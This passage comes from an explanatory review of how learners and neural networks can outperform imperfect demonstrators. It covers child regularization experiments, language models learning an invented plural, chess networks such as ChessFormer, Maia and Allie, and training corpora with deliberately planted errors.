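A learner can also regularize without expecting rules at all. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in a mathematical paper also called *When learners surpass their models*, describe one that chooses between two forms. Its probability of using the first form can be 0, 1/L, 2/L and so on up to 1. Hearing the first form raises the probability by one step and hearing the second lowers it by one step, unless it is already at the end of the scale. If the parents use the first form with probability ν, the learner's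 long-run average is

P(L, ν) = 1 + (1/L) [(L + 1) / (λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1 / (λ − 1)]

where λ = ν/(1 − ν). With L = 1, the learner repeats whatever it heard last and so matches its parents. With more steps, it uses the first form more often than they do whenever ν is above one half. For parents who are right 70% of the time, seven steps give 89%, close to Simon's figure. Because L is free to vary, this agreement shows only that such a learner could explain his signing.

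The model regularizes because its steps always have the same size. When ν is 0.7, it takes about seven steps up for every three down, so it spends most of its time near the top of the scale. Cross-entropy training works differently, because a model learns less from an example it already expected. If the model gives the first form probability q, an example of that form raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − q, and an example of the other form lowers them in proportion to q. The average change is proportional to

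ν(1 − q) − (1 − ν)q = ν − q

and stops only when the model matches its source. Two learners can therefore hear the same sentences and end up with different habits because of how they update, even though neither knows which form is correct.

### When the variation means something

Regularizing loses nothing when the variation is random, but it can erase a distinction the speaker intends. Schwab, Lew-Williams and Goldberg (2018), in *When regularization gets it wrong*, taught 20 adults and 20 six-year-olds to describe puppets using two invented words, "dax" and "po". One word went with the female puppets and the other with the male ones, but participants had to learn the words for two inanimate puppets individually. One word came up twice as often as the other.

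After 36 practice sentences, adults chose the right word 99% of the time for familiar puppets and 90% of the time for new puppets whose gender determined the right word. Children scored 59% and 50%, where 50% is chance. Seventeen of the children relied heavily on one word, which for six of them was the rarer one. Eight other six-year-olds identified every puppet's gender correctly, so the children's difficulty was not in recognizing gender.

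When another 20 children only had to choose between two sentences, none strongly favoured either word. They chose correctly 67% of the time for familiar puppets but were still at chance for new ones. On this easier task, the children therefore showed some knowledge of individual puppets but no sign of having learned the gender rule.

Children can make mistakes that are absent from the examples they learn from. English-speaking children often say "goed" for a while, although the adults around them say "went". They later correct this because they consistently hear "went" as the past tense of "go". Simon's parents gave him no such consistent evidence against their own most common mistakes.

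### Language models learning an invented plural

Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, tested two OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025 on a related task that researchers had already given to people. The learner is shown nine invented nouns and then forms the plurals of six new ones. Some of the nine take the regular plural ending "-ka", and the rest each take a different ending. People learned from pictures and sentences, while the models read short paragraphs in their prompt and had no further training. The table shows how often people and each model used "-ka" for the new nouns.

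| Learner | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plurals in the examples with "-ka" | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| gpt-4o | 41.7% | 5% |

On average, both o3-mini and the adults came close to the frequencies in their examples. But many of o3-mini's 15 runs in each condition used "-ka" either every time or not at all, and the adults also differed widely from one another. The match therefore holds more for the averages than for individual runs or people. In Hudson Kam and Newport's experiments, by contrast, most adults varied their own speech.

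The gpt-4o model used "-ka" much less often than it appeared in the examples. Like the children, it used the ending far less when most nouns were exceptions. It ran at temperature 0, where a model that had learned only the overall frequency of each ending would choose "-ka" every time. No run did, so gpt-4o was neither matching those frequencies nor maximizing.

The similarity between o3-mini and adults did not hold in another of Ma and Xu's experiments, where both judged whether sentences followed the grammar of a different invented language. People learned much of the grammar, but o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence, including correct ones. In many runs, its stated reasoning was that it was comparing the sentences with the examples it remembered.

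### Infants who finish a failed action

Regularization can only strengthen what demonstrators already do. If none of them performs the correct action, lowering the temperature leaves its frequency at zero. To perform that action, a learner has to work out what the demonstrators were trying to do, which some machine learning methods are also designed to do.

Infants seem able to work out what an adult is trying to do even when the adult fails. In an experiment the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff reported in 1995, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with an object. For example, the adult tried to pull apart a toy dumbbell, but one hand kept slipping off the end. When the infants got the object, they completed the action about as often as infants who had seen the adult succeed, and much more often than infants who had seen neither demonstration.

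The failed attempts may only have drawn infants' attention to the part of the dumbbell that comes off. To test this, Meltzoff had a mechanical device make similar movements and slip in the same way. Infants who watched the device were much less likely to pull the dumbbell apart than those who watched a person. This supports the idea that the latter group was responding to what the person was trying to do, although a hand may also hold an infant's attention better than a machine.

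Older children can copy actions faithfully even when those actions achieve nothing. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first put the stick into a hole in the top, which had no effect on the reward, and then into a lower opening to get the reward out. When the box was opaque, children and chimpanzees tended to copy both steps. When it was transparent and they could see that the first step was useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped it, but the children kept copying it.

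Both results would make sense if children copy whatever an adult seems to do on purpose. A slipping hand looks like an accident, while putting a stick into a hole looks deliberate, and a child may assume the adult has a reason for it. A child who learns this way would leave out a demonstrator's slips but still copy deliberate actions based on a mistaken belief about what works.

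## Chess networks trained on amateur games

Chess allows a more exact comparison between an imitator and its demonstrators than grammar does. Websites such as Lichess keep a record of billions of games, mistakes included, and rate each player by results. On the widely used Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, where a draw counts as half a win. That is 76% for a lead of 200 points and 95% for a lead of 500. Chess programs that play far better than any person can also judge individual moves, so researchers can tell a bad move from one that is merely unusual.

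### When an imitator can beat its best demonstrator

Zhang and colleagues use the word transcendence for an imitator that outperforms every one of its demonstrators, whom they call experts. Their definition needs a reward r(x, y) for giving answer y to question x. In chess, the question is the game so far, the answer is a move, and the reward could be the chance of winning after that move. If R(f) is the average reward of a player who answers according to f, an imitator f̂ transcends its k experts when

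R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ).

Their Proposition 1 is the limit described earlier for an imitator that samples from exactly what it has learned. Its reward is the average of the experts' rewards:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

The proof relies on every expert being equally likely to have answered any given question. Suppose one player finds the right move 90% of the time in openings and 50% of the time in endgames, and another does the reverse. Over an equal mix of openings and endgames, each player is right 70% of the time, and so is an imitator that learns equally from both players in each phase. But if each player supplies 80% of the examples in the phase they are good at, the imitator is right 82% of the time, even at T = 1. Zhang and colleagues leave this case to future work. It could well arise in chess, because players choose their openings and so tend to reach positions they know.

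Proposition 2 concerns lower temperatures. As the temperature approaches zero, the imitator's reward approaches that of always giving the most common answer. The imitator transcends at every temperature below some threshold if and only if that reward is higher than the best expert's.

Propositions 3 and 4 describe two cases where an imitator sampling at a temperature near 0 plays perfectly. In Proposition 3, a single expert picks a move at random with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best one. With 20 possible moves and ρ = 0.9, this expert plays the best move 14.5% of the time and each of the others 4.5% of the time. The imitator plays the best move every time. In Proposition 4, each expert plays perfectly in one kind of position and at random in all others. Ten such specialists, each perfect in a different kind of position, produce the same average frequencies, so the imitator combines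 their knowledge and again plays the best move every time.

Random errors make both cases easy, because no wrong move is more common than the right one. The experts' errors need not be random, though, as long as they differ. Suppose two players each find the right move 45% of the time and otherwise make one particular tempting mistake, which is different for each player. Each player's most common move is wrong, but when their probabilities are averaged, the right move has 45% and each mistake has 27.5%. Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the experts. In this example, a vote between the players' most common moves would fail, while the imitator succeeds because it averages their probabilities.

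The proofs use an unusual formula for temperature, which replaces each probability q(y) with exp(q(y)/T) and then rescales. The usual formula uses q(y)^(1/T) instead. If the right answer has a probability of 80% and four wrong ones have 5% each, the formula in the proofs lowers the right answer to 35% at T = 1, while the usual one leaves it at 80%. Both put all the probability on the most probable answer as T approaches 0, so the propositions hold either way. In the experiments, a temperature of 1 has its usual meaning.

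### Networks that learned only from weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of 50 million parameters, called ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500, on Lichess games from 2023. The number in each name is the highest player rating in its training data. A limit of 1000 is low for Lichess, where the average rating in 2020 was 1525 and only 5% of players were below 1000, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020).

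The networks learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time. They never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate them, the researchers had each network play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The researchers had estimated those levels' Lichess ratings at 1552, 1842 and 2142 from games against bots that imitate people.

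At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its limit at any temperature. The comparison with human players is indirect because it relies on two sets of computer opponents, and ratings can vary considerably between groups of opponents. But ChessFormer 1000's lead of nearly 500 points leaves room for considerable error.

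Zhang and colleagues then looked at how the moves themselves changed. They took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature near zero against the weakest Stockfish level. For each of its turns, they sampled 100 alternative moves at T = 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. They repeated the comparison at T = 0.75.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In Stockfish's top five |
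|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The average improvement is only about two percentage points per move, but it adds up over the roughly 38 moves the network makes in a game. Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions, but in a few it raised the chance of winning by more than five points. That fits how amateurs lose, by playing reasonably until one serious blunder. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and only one rook move avoids a heavy loss. At T = 1 the network often plays a different move, but as the temperature falls it plays the saving move more consistently.

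Even at a sampling temperature near zero, the network missed Stockfish's first choice 70% of the time. It played like a more consistent amateur but hadn't learned anything that its demonstrators never played. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### How much illegal moves could matter

A ChessFormer can produce illegal moves. In the experiment, it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. Raising the temperature makes illegal moves more likely, so part of the rating gap between low and high temperatures could come from forfeits rather than differences in quality of play.

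If each try is illegal with probability e, independently of the others, the network forfeits on a given turn with probability e⁵. Over 38 turns, it would forfeit 1% of its games at e = 20%, 9% at e = 30% and 32% at e = 40%. Forfeits therefore matter only if illegal moves are very common on average or are concentrated in difficult positions, such as when the king is in check. Forfeits could quite possibly matter at T = 1.5, the highest temperature in the experiment. This seems less likely at T = 1 for a network that can play a decent game.

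Near temperature zero, the rule has the opposite effect. All five tries nearly always give the same move, so an illegal first try nearly always loses the game. A network whose top move was illegal on 1% of turns would forfeit 32% of its games. The ratings of about 1500 may therefore slightly understate how well the networks choose among legal moves. Forfeits could exaggerate the benefit of lowering the temperature, but they cannot explain why ChessFormer 1000 beat its limit.

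### Why ChessFormer 1500 fell short

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500-rated players in the training data were too alike. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, so removing the slips reveals a better player. In their view, a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in this way, because 1500-rated players lack knowledge and their most common move reflects that.

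Evidence for this comes from positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games. Players' moves in these positions were most varied in the games capped at 1000, less varied at 1300 and least varied at 1500, as the explanation predicts. Variety was measured as entropy divided by its maximum for the number of legal moves.

This is weak support. Positions that recur so often come mostly from openings and endgames, so the middle of the game, where many blunders happen, is largely missing. Entropy also rises when players choose between two good openings, even though neither choice is an error. With only three networks, other explanations remain possible. For example, a network of this size that plays without the board position as input may not get much beyond 1500 whatever its training data. Training a larger network on the same games would help show whether size is the limit.

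### Mistakes that players share

McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two colleagues found that they could predict weak players' blunders, which would be impossible if those players made good moves interrupted by random blunders. They trained Maia, a family of nine networks built to imitate people, on 12 million Lichess games per network. Each network learned from players in a different 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Given a position from a new game, a network's prediction is the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

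The best of the nine Maia networks matched the human's move 53% of the time. Versions of Stockfish matched it at most 41% of the time, and versions of Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing itself, at most 46%. Each Maia network was most accurate for players rated near those it had learned from. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto group that hosts the project, concludes that 1100-rated players have a distinct style, and that weaker players differ from stronger ones in more than how often they make mistakes.

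Maia also predicts the exact move in more than 25% of terrible blunders, such as leaving the queen to be captured. Its prediction is the move to which it assigns the highest probability, so at a temperature near 0 it would make these blunders every time. In the remaining cases, playing the top move would avoid that particular blunder, though not necessarily others. The team's announcement, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, shows a position in which a tempting pawn move is wrong. The Maias for lower ratings choose it, and those for ratings above about 1500 do not.

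McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers their chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. On a test set where half the moves were blunders, it was right 71.7% of the time when given the players' ratings and remaining time. Another network predicted whether more than 10% of the people who had faced a common position had blundered there, and it was right 76.9% of the time. The second task may have been easier because grouping people averages out their individual slips, leaving the errors that depend on the position and that many players share.

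### A network that plays like a committee

Each Maia is stronger than the players it learned from. Anderson and colleagues explain that playing Maia 1100 is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The explanation given in the project's code repository, *maia chess*, is that the networks make "the average move", though more exactly they make the most common one. Zhang and colleagues later set out to study the same effect in networks designed to play like people.

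A network's similarity to human players is usually measured by the share of their moves it predicts correctly, which hides this effect. Suppose that players in some position make a good move 70% of the time and a blunder 30% of the time. A network that always chooses the good move matches them 70% of the time, while one that chooses each move as often as they do matches them only 58% of the time. A network can therefore rank first at predicting human moves while making fewer mistakes than the players it predicts.

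*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) also reports "expected accuracy", the average probability that a network gave to the move actually played. This is how often the network would match people if it sampled its moves, so the measure gives the network credit for putting some probability on their mistakes.

### Telling the network how good the player is

When the input includes a player's rating, training pushes the network to match how often players with similar ratings choose each move, rather than the average over all players. Maia instead uses a separate network for each range of ratings, but these networks can contradict one another. One may predict that players at a certain level find the right move while the next predicts that slightly better players miss it.

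In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) used a single network that learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each range of ratings. It receives one embedding for the player and one for the opponent. In 27% of the positions they tested, the probability the network gave the correct move rose at every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the original Maias. Changing the player's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating did so in up to 6%. Maia-2 also usually gave more probability than Maia 1900 to the moves people played, and its advantage was greater on blunders than on the best moves.

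Ranges treat a player rated 1199 and one rated 1201 as different kinds of player. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, avoid this in a network called Allie. It learns one embedding for a weak player, e_weak, and one for a strong player, e_strong, and represents a rating k by a mixture of the two:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

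A rating of 500 gives the weak embedding, 3000 gives the strong one, and ratings in between give a mix, so 1500 is 60% weak and 40% strong. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method in Maia-3, with the two ends at 0 and 5000. The best human players are rated around 3000, so the network has no human games from which to learn what a player near the top of that scale would do. Maia-3 treats the 64 squares of the board as tokens and is different from the text-only ChessFormers. Siu and Istead let the user describe the player's strength in ordinary language.

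The table shows how often each network's top move matched the human's on 884,049 positions from fast games.

| Network | How it receives ratings | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | One network for each range | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | One embedding for each range | 52.0% |
| Allie | Mixture of two embeddings | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 | Mixture of two embeddings | 57.1% |

The networks differ in many other ways, so the table does not show that mixtures are better than ranges. For example, Allie and Maia-3 take the earlier moves of the game as input, while Maia-2 does not. No network could reach 100%, because the same person may choose a different move when a position comes up again.

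Users of CSSLab's *Maia-3*, the program that runs the network, can set rating and temperature separately. With the rating at 1100, the network should play something like a single 1100-rated player at T = 1. At T = 0, it plays like a committee of such players, always choosing the move with the highest predicted probability.

### How strong the imitators of strong players are

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Maia and several versions of Allie in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version of Allie sampled its moves at T = 1, with its rating set to match the opponent's. Another always played its most probable move, with its rating set to 2500. The table gives each system's rating, estimated from its games against players at either end of the rating range.

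| System | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled at T = 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top move, set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with search | 1196 | 2528 |

Against weaker players, sampling produced play close to the demonstrators' level, as the theory predicts. Allie imitated players rated about 1100 and performed at 1134. Maia performed more than 100 points higher, as a group choosing moves by majority vote might.

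The column for players rated 2500 allows a fairer comparison between sampling and taking the top move, because both versions of Allie were imitating players of about that strength. Taking the top move raised Allie's rating by 124 points but still left it 240 points below those players. A ChessFormer trained only on games by players rated below 1000 outperformed them by almost twice that 240-point gap.

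Low temperature cannot make up the difference because many of Allie's errors at this level are not copied from strong players. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and the network has to predict the move they choose in one step. The researchers report that it lost pieces in ways that strong players do not. A network that imitates experts therefore errs both by copying their mistakes and by failing to predict their moves, and the second can be the larger source of error.

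Adding search closed the gap. The version in the last row tries out continuations before it moves, and tries more of them where it predicts that a person would think for longer. It judges the resulting positions with its own estimate of who will win, learned from the results of human games. It performed at 2528 against players rated 2500 without any help from a stronger chess program. Although it learned chess entirely from people, it did more than repeat their most common choice because it checked moves in advance.

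### Players who run out of time

The training data for the earlier Maias and Maia-3 left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, so these networks never learned how people play in a rush. For *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (November 2026), Dziwniel and Lu included such moves in the training data. They trained two networks of 23 million parameters on the same games, but gave only one of them the players' remaining time, the time limit for the game and the pace of recent moves.

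They then sampled moves at T = 1 and measured how much worse each was than the best available move, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value). People lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had more than half their time left, and 136 when they had less than 5% left. The network that was given the remaining time stayed within a few centipawns of the human average throughout. The network without that information was slightly too weak when players had plenty of time, and 14.9 centipawns too strong when they had almost none.

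In positions where the player was almost out of time, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the network that was given the remaining time on 11.4%, and the network that was not on 9.5%. The first network's rate fell to 9.0% when it was given the same positions with a comfortable amount of time, so its errors depended on the clock as well as the board. These results come from one training run of each network, though the pattern in how well they predicted moves held across three pairs of shorter runs.

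The close match between error rates of 11.4% and 11.6% is strong, direct evidence that an imitator sampling at T = 1 errs as often as its demonstrators. But this holds only when the network's input includes the factors that the errors depend on. A network trained without the clock minimizes its loss by averaging hurried and unhurried play, so its overall error rate can be roughly right even though it is wrong for each kind of play.

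### Sampled strength and top-move strength

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) shows how much the two ways of playing can differ. It starts from a powerful network that was released by the Leela project and plays without looking ahead. The network's demonstrator was a program's search, and the network learned to copy how often that search examined each move. The search examines some moves only to find out that they are bad, so a network that samples at T = 1 will sometimes play moves that the search would have rejected.

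In August 2026 they reported on several versions of this network that they had trained further through self-play, some with a penalty to keep them close to the original. The researchers held one tournament in which every network played its top move and another in which every network sampled its moves. The table shows some of the results, with the original network set at zero in each tournament.

| Network | Rating with top moves | Rating when sampled | Entropy of its moves |
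|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Original, at a lower temperature | same top moves | 361 | 0.39 |
| Trained further, no penalty | −0.5 | 660 | 0.22 |
| Penalty for dropping moves the original finds likely | 16.6 | 501 | 1.56 |
| Penalty for playing moves the original finds unlikely | 9.6 | 585 | 1.52 |

The versions' ratings spanned about 670 points when the networks sampled their moves, but only about 30 when they played their top moves. The version with no penalty would score about 98% against the original if both sampled, yet the two were equally good when both played their top moves. Someone who had seen only the sampled games would conclude that further training had produced a much better player.

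Merely lowering the original network's temperature gained 361 points. The temperature varied by position and was lower when the network was more certain who would win. In one endgame, the network assigns a 69% probability to a move that wins at once and 27% to a check that does not. At T = 1, it misses the win almost a third of the time, but at the lower temperature it always plays the winning move.

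The table only partly supports Miłosz and colleagues' claim that a network's strength when sampling moves tracks how concentrated its choices are. The two versions with a penalty spread their choices almost as widely as the original but still gained 500 points or more, which put them well ahead of the original at a lower temperature. Entropy doesn't distinguish harmless alternatives from losing moves, so those versions may have shifted probability from losing moves to harmless ones.

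Training on good demonstrations does not guarantee a good player either. Another copy of the network, trained on the correct solutions to chess puzzles, solved 96.8% of new puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its top-move rating fell by 258 points. The solutions contained no mistakes, but puzzle positions are not typical of those that come up in a game.

Lowering the temperature also did not help in positions where the original network's top move was wrong. In 71% of the wrong puzzle answers the researchers examined, the right move ranked second, and changing the temperature never changes the ranking. Further training with either penalty moved the right move into first place in about 29% of those cases, but never where the original network had given it a probability below 5%.

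## Corpora with errors planted on purpose

Chess programs can evaluate a player's moves, but nobody knows exactly how often players of a given strength would go wrong in a given position. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by writing the training text themselves. If they make 30% of the statements about a subject false, an imitator that matches its demonstrators should be wrong 30% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. Researchers also choose the form of the falsehoods, so they can compare scattered errors with shared ones at the same error rate.

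Invented subject matter helps too, because a model cannot have learned the right answers elsewhere. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses biographies of 2,000 fictional people, half of whom have two biographies that contradict each other. Deleting one biography from each contradictory pair gives a clean corpus for comparison.

### A fictional world and its experts

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model invent new names for everything. They simulated experts with different beliefs about this world. In one experiment, each expert believed the correct version of any fact with probability c, called the expert's coverage. Otherwise, the expert believed a false version that named another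 entity of the same type, such as the wrong country.

The experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million of these paragraphs and asked it to complete sentences about every fact. When sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' coverage, as matching predicts. With greedy decoding, a model trained on paragraphs from 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts got more than 80% right.

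Each simulated expert has fixed beliefs and repeats the same mistake in every paragraph. Greedy decoding therefore gains nothing from more text by the same expert; it needs more independent experts. If 100 experts each know 20% of the facts, about 20 know any given fact, and the other 80 give many different wrong answers. With only ten experts, there is a 38% chance that at most one of them knows the fact, and then the right answer is unlikely to stand out.

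### Selection and generalization

Abreu and colleagues call this way of outperforming the experts skill denoising, and it works only when the experts make different errors. Their second way, skill selection, can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know a subject write more about it. The chess theorems did not settle this case.

Take two experts, a and b. On question x, they are right with probability r_a(x) and r_b(x), and they supply fractions g_a(x) and g_b(x) of the training answers. An imitator at T = 1 is right with probability g_a r_a + g_b r_b. To beat a, it needs g_b(r_b − r_a) to be positive on average over the questions. To beat b, it needs g_a(r_a − r_b) to be positive on average. Adding the two requirements gives the condition that the paper proves:

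E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where E is the average over questions. In words, each expert should tend to supply more of the answers where they are the better of the two. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If a is better at everything and also writes more about everything, the average is positive, but mixing in b's answers still makes the imitator worse than a.

For the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert a different accuracy s in each cluster. An expert wrote down a believed fact with probability

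αs + (1 − α)

so that at α = 1 experts never wrote about clusters they knew nothing about, and at α = 0 they wrote about everything equally. The researchers tried values of α between 0.8 and 1. Accuracy rose with α and came close to 100% when there were enough experts, even though each of them knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

A high α matters because people who know nothing about a subject can greatly outnumber those who know it well. Suppose that 1% of experts know a cluster perfectly and the rest know none of it. At α = 0.8, the ignorant majority write down a fifth of their false beliefs, and only about 5% of the statements about that cluster are true. At α = 0.99, just over half are true. If the majority all shared one mistake, a model using greedy decoding would repeat it at α = 0.8 but give the right answer at α = 0.99. However, the published method seems to draw each expert's false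 beliefs at random, as in the denoising experiment. If so, the near-perfect scores are partly due to denoising, and the experiment is a weaker test of shared misconceptions than the theory would suggest.

Skill generalization, the third route, concerns questions that no single expert can answer. One expert may know who wrote a film and another may know what award that writer received, but neither can name the award won by the film's writer. The researchers gave the experts no false beliefs and used a larger model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. They trained it on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. On two-step questions that needed two experts, the model was right 34% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type scored 20%.

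When the model wrote down the intermediate step, here the name of the film's writer, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into selection, because each step is a question some expert can answer.

Their explanation of generalization depends on networks favoring simple solutions. Memorizing two-step facts takes one entry per example, while combining single facts takes one entry per single fact, plus a fixed overhead for learning to combine them. A network that favors the smaller total should start combining facts once it has seen enough two-step examples. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 single facts, the model should already have reached that point unless the overhead is large, yet it still failed on two-thirds of the questions. Networks evidently don't settle on the simplest solution as reliably as the explanation requires.

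### One right solution and one wrong one

The simulated experts disagree in so many ways that greedy decoding usually gives the correct answer. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training itself favours true statements over equally common false ones. Its corpus includes 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matches these frequencies gives both solutions the same probability, so any preference for the truth shows up as a departure from 50%.

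Some corpora contained random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In others, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov trained networks from scratch on each corpus. For every problem, a program listed all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced, 12 on average for random errors. The measure was

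share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the whole list. Only one wrong solution per problem ever appeared in the corpus, so a frequency-matching model scores exactly 50% however long the list is.

The table gives the results, averaged over four training runs. In the two middle columns, the comparison uses only the wrong solution that was in the corpus.

| Parameters | Random errors: share against the full list | Random errors: share against the one in the corpus | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution scores higher | Consistent false rule: share |
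|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these networks gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, and the others gave it less than half. The low figures aren't evidence that small networks favor wrong solutions, because the smallest was bad at mathematics even without planted errors. When Krestnikov trained networks on a similar corpus with no errors, the largest gave correct solutions 99.7% of the probability, but the smallest gave them only 64.1% and spread the rest over wrong solutions that weren't in its training data. On a second corpus, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the correct solution's share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters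 and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

The correct solution had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any size. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When both solutions were the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result. When half the paragraphs in the corpus had every "France" replaced with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", the networks preferred the true version of a new paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs.

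The 59% departs from matching, since a network that had reached the lowest possible loss on these problems would score 50%. One plausible reason is that the network can learn the rules of algebra once and use them everywhere, but has to memorize each random error separately. Another is that the measure ignores wrong solutions outside the list. A network that assigned 50% probability to the correct solution, 35% to the listed errors and 15% to other strings would also score 59%. Krestnikov recorded only shares in many of the runs, so the existing results cannot fully distinguish between these explanations.

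### Why comparing pairs exaggerates the preference

Earlier studies usually paired a right answer with a wrong one and counted how often the model gave the right one a higher probability. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but cannot predict which of 12 errors will appear. It gives the right solution 50% and each error about 4%, so the right solution wins every comparison even though the model is only reproducing the frequencies in the corpus. At 86 million parameters, the right solution's share of the probability is 9 points above chance when measured against the full list of errors. Measuring against only the error in the corpus raises this to 27.6 points, and counting pairwise wins raises it to 37.4, both three to four times the properly measured effect.

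This problem invalidated the main argument of the first version of Krestnikov's paper. That version proposed that networks favour truth because a correct system takes less information to describe than a false one, and that the preference should grow as the false system becomes more complicated. As evidence, it compared corpora with different numbers of false rules, applying one of the rules at random to each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the proportion of pairs that the smallest network got right from 47% to 79%, and ten rules raised it to 90%. But the correct solution's share against the full list was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

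A cleaner experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a table to the result of a multiplication, with tables of 1 to 64 numbers. As the table grew, the 86-million-parameter network's preference for the truth rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the error in the corpus, but fell slightly, to 51.3%, when measured against the full list. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that preference grows with complexity, along with the claims that networks slightly favour a consistent false rule over the truth and that they prefer the truth to random errors at every size.

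The same experiment included the only consistent rule that networks tended not to adopt. Its table held a single number, so it always added the same amount to the first multiplication. The correct solution's share was above 50% at every network size, from 62.6% in the smallest to 55.6% in the largest. Krestnikov has no measured explanation. The rule left the rest of each worked solution correct, so it may have conflicted with what the network learned from the other steps.

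### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

Frequency matters much more when the correct and false rules are not equally common. The smallest network favored a consistent false rule over the correct one in 72% of pairs when the false rule appeared in 60% of solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it appeared in 80%. The pair comparison is fair because each problem has only one false form. A consistent false rule of this kind is the shared error from the table at the start.

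Random errors behave differently. When Krestnikov gave each problem four random errors and one correct solution, matching the corpus frequencies would have given the correct solution a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter network gave it 36.1%. That leaves an average of at most 16% for each of the four errors in the corpus. The correct solution can therefore often remain the most probable even when wrong solutions are four times as common.

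When the corpus contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the kind of error affected how many problems the networks solved with greedy decoding. On three of the four types of problem, the 86-million-parameter networks solved about 70% after training with random errors and about 47% after training with a consistent false rule. The networks never solved the fourth type, multi-step arithmetic, whatever errors the corpus contained.

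### Arithmetic with random answers

Networks can tolerate many wrong answers in their training data if those answers have nothing in common. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 14 million parameters to add numbers written with the last digit first. The networks began with correct sums of up to 10 digits. They then repeatedly answered slightly longer problems and trained on their own answers, until they had covered 18 digits.

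The researchers next added 19-digit problems and replaced some of the answers with random numbers of the same length. The networks still performed well when 80% of the added answers were random. But the shorter problems kept their original answers, so the error rate across the whole corpus was below 80%, and the networks had already learned a good deal about addition.
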